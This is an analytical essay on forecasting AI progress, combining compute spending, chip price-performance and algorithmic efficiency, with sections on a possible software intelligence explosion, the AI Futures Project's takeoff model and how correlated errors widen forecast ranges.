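A university might currently be able to afford a training run of 10²³ FLOP and want to match a model that takes 10²⁶. If its budget stays the same and chip price-performance grows 1.49-fold a year, algorithmic progress must close the rest of the gap. The university catches up in 4.6 years if algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and in eight years if it grows 1.6-fold.

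Whether efficiency gains require large training runs affects how quickly dangerous abilities spread. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improves quickly and everybody can copy the improvements, people with modest budgets could soon train models that help with making biological weapons. Gains that appear only in large runs would delay this. Good data and distillation would speed it up, because small developers can use them immediately. Ho suggests that distillation may help to explain how DeepSeek nearly matched OpenAI's o1 within months. Knowing how much of the measured progress comes from data is therefore especially important for forecasting what small developers can do.

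### If AI automates AI research

A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, produce better AI systems and so do the research faster, without needing more chips. Whether the loop speeds up depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If research effort rises in step with efficiency, each doubling of efficiency takes

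2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. The loop speeds up when r is above 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* gives r a median of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates. At 1.2, each doubling takes 11% less time than the last.

Scale dependence lowers the estimate of r. Like estimates of λ/β, estimates of r can be inflated by gains that came from larger training runs rather than research, and Ho writes that existing models of the explosion don't account for this. If half the past gain would disappear at fixed compute, r falls from 1.2 to 0.6, and each doubling takes 59% longer than the last. If 60% of the gain remains, as in the current version of the Gundlach study, r is about 0.7 and the loop still slows down.

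A second correction roughly doubles r. Many estimates assume that efficiency has improved threefold a year, while Ho guesses tenfold, which is about twice as large on a logarithmic scale. The two corrections nearly cancel when applied to a starting value of 1.2, but each could easily be wrong by half, so their cancelling is no reason for confidence in the result. Ho now thinks an explosion is less likely than before, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold efficiency gain in a year at about 15%.

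Scale dependence could also make an explosion more likely. In Forethought's picture, each level of compute has its own pool of methods, which researchers can explore only once training runs are large enough for those methods to work. If AI takes over research after another large increase in compute, it may find many useful methods that nobody could test before. Past rates of progress at 10¹⁸ FLOP would then be a poor guide to what is possible at 10²⁸ or 10³². Automated researchers might also find better training data or methods that work equally well at every scale, neither of which needs larger runs. Ho doubts that large gains of this kind are easy to find, since human researchers would probably have found them already.

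The argument for a slower loop deserves more weight than the argument for a faster one because it rests on measurements, though these come from very small models. Support for a faster loop comes mostly from how little anyone knows about methods at larger scales. That uncertainty is a good reason to widen the range for r, but a weak reason to raise the central estimate.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is weaker evidence against compute bottlenecks than it seems. The doubling is relative to March 2024 to October 2025, and the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica notes that the estimate drops to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Davidson thinks the finding counts against only the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra research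 labour barely helps unless compute growth speeds up too. A milder bottleneck, which would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace, is consistent with a doubling.

Experiment compute may explain part of the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive should buy them more experiments, so AI assistance and experiment compute tend to rise together. In one model Tadepalli uses, doubling the trend growth of experiment compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as some of them report. Staff at Anthropic estimated in informal polls that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. At OpenAI, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute to keep using the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this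 trade implies the newest models make work only 1.3 times as fast and overall progress 10–12% faster.

A limit on chips would slow AI-assisted research considerably if Tadepalli is right, but a limit on training compute alone might not slow it much if METR's attribution is right.

### How the AI Futures Project links the factors

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts with a model that includes some of these links. The model's inputs are preset paths over time for human research staff, training compute and experiment compute. As effective compute (training compute multiplied by software efficiency) rises, AI systems take over more of the coding and get better at choosing experiments, a skill called research taste. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. Software efficiency then grows according to an equation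 like the one Whitfill's team uses, in which ideas get harder to find.

In the AI Futures Project's model, better AI and more experiment compute both speed up algorithmic progress. But the last step still multiplies training compute by algorithmic efficiency, so a method's gain doesn't depend on the size of the training run. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* as ending with the same multiplication. In the AI Futures Project's model, spending also doesn't respond to better algorithms, because the compute paths are fixed in advance. The model leaves out automated hardware research, which the forecasters allow for by judgement.

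A revision in August 2026 added another link by simulating the training of the leading AI system. A new algorithm now has no effect in the model until a company trains a system with it. This change made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

After METR published its findings on Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. Even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They therefore kept only the simulated futures in which it happened by then. In those futures, the median date for AI that a company would prefer to the best human researchers is February 2027. They also tried requiring a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, which made the predicted dates later.

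Filtering in this way makes proper use of the links, because one observation changes the forecaster's estimates of every uncertain quantity at once, including research taste, automation and the difficulty of finding ideas. A forecaster with three separate trends would have raised only the algorithmic rate. But a mistake in the observation also affects all of these linked estimates. If extra experiments caused much of the acceleration, for example, the filter keeps the wrong futures.

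Feedback also changes the dates less than one might expect. Most of the group's simple extrapolations leave out any further speed-up from automation, and most give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Revised inputs can change the dates more. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

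A linked model can be small. Thomas Kwa of METR built a version of this model with only eight parameters, which makes it easier to see which assumption produces the result.

### Correlated errors

Suppose somebody forecasts effective compute several years ahead, with standard deviations of 0.3 orders of magnitude for spending, 0.2 for chip price-performance and 0.4 for algorithms. If the errors are independent, the variances add:

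√(0.3² + 0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.54.

If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the total variance also includes, for each pair, twice the correlation times the product of the two standard deviations. These terms add 0.26 to the variance, which raises the total standard deviation to 0.74. The table assumes that errors are normally distributed on the logarithmic scale.

| Correlations | Standard deviation | 80% range around the median | Chance of at least ten times the median |
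|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | 4.9× either way | 3% |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.74 | 8.9× either way | 9% |
| 0.5 for algorithms with each of the others, −0.2 for spending with chips | 0.68 | 7.5× either way | 7% |
| −0.5 for spending with algorithms, none otherwise | 0.41 | 3.4× either way | 1% |

The median is the same in every row, but correlation can almost triple the chance of a very large surprise. This is as serious for an investor who needs to know how badly things could go as it is for governments preparing for AI to arrive early, because the chance of falling to a tenth of the median rises by the same amount.

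Using the same correlation for every pair is convenient, but the correlations probably differ. Investor confidence pushes forecast errors in spending and algorithms in the same direction, while a rush of orders can push errors in spending and price-performance in opposite directions. The third row allows for both effects, and its result is close to the second row's.

In the last row, the main uncertainty is how to divide past progress between compute and algorithms, so the errors partly cancel. This case is most relevant to a forecast that extends current trends. Positive correlations are more realistic if the forecaster is unsure whether the investment boom will last. Independent errors lie between these cases, so assuming them is a reasonable default when it's unclear which case applies, but it is a poor way to estimate the chance of extremes.

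### Choosing between a product and a linked forecast

A rough formula shows when the simple product is good enough. Let k measure how strongly algorithms follow compute, so that if compute grows by a factor of G each year, efficiency grows in proportion to G^k. If compute growth changes from G_old to G_new for T years, the simple product is wrong by a factor of about

(G_old / G_new)^(k × T).

If the factors are independent, k is zero and forecasting them separately causes no error. If compute grows 5.2-fold a year and all of a threefold yearly efficiency gain depends on that growth, k is 0.67. If compute growth then falls to fourfold a year for two years, the forecast is too high by a factor of 1.4. This error is small compared with an 80% range that spans a factor of nearly five in either direction, so a more complicated model would improve the forecast little.

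Larger changes have different effects, as the next table shows. It gives growth in effective compute over four years, starting from annual growth of 3.5-fold in spending, 1.49-fold in price-performance and threefold in algorithms. In the slowdown scenario, spending grows only twofold a year, and the linked forecasts let chip prices respond with an elasticity of −0.1. In the freeze scenario, neither training nor experiment compute grows.

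| Scenario | Independent trends | Half of algorithmic progress follows compute | All of it follows compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend continues | 60,000× | 60,000× | 60,000× |
| Spending growth slows | 6,400× | 4,100× | 2,100× |
| Compute freezes | 81× | 9× | 1× |

For the slowdown, the simple product is too high by a factor of 1.6 if half of algorithmic progress follows compute, and by a factor of three if all of it does. A factor of three equals about seven months of growth at the slower rate, so the independent forecast is still usable for many purposes even if the link is strong. For the freeze, the forecasts differ greatly. The forecast in the last column is too low there, because companies can keep learning from experiments with the chips they have.

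A linked forecast should start with total compute and divide it between final training runs and experiments, because the two affect algorithms differently. It should split algorithmic progress into at least three parts: discoveries, which depend on experiments and researchers; gains from known methods, which depend on the size of the training run; and better data, which may depend on none of these. A forecaster can give each part a range, then run thousands of simulations, each using a value drawn from every range. Any cause that affects several factors, such as investors' confidence, should have a single value in each simulation that applies to all of them. The correlations then follow from the model, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess them.

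The year to February 2026 is a useful test of such a model because training compute and capabilities moved differently. A version in which efficiency depends entirely on training scale fails this test. Versions with a strong link through experiment compute and versions with no link both pass, so the test can't narrow the range of k much further. Forecasters should therefore run the model with a weak link and a strong one, and publish both results whenever they lead to different decisions.
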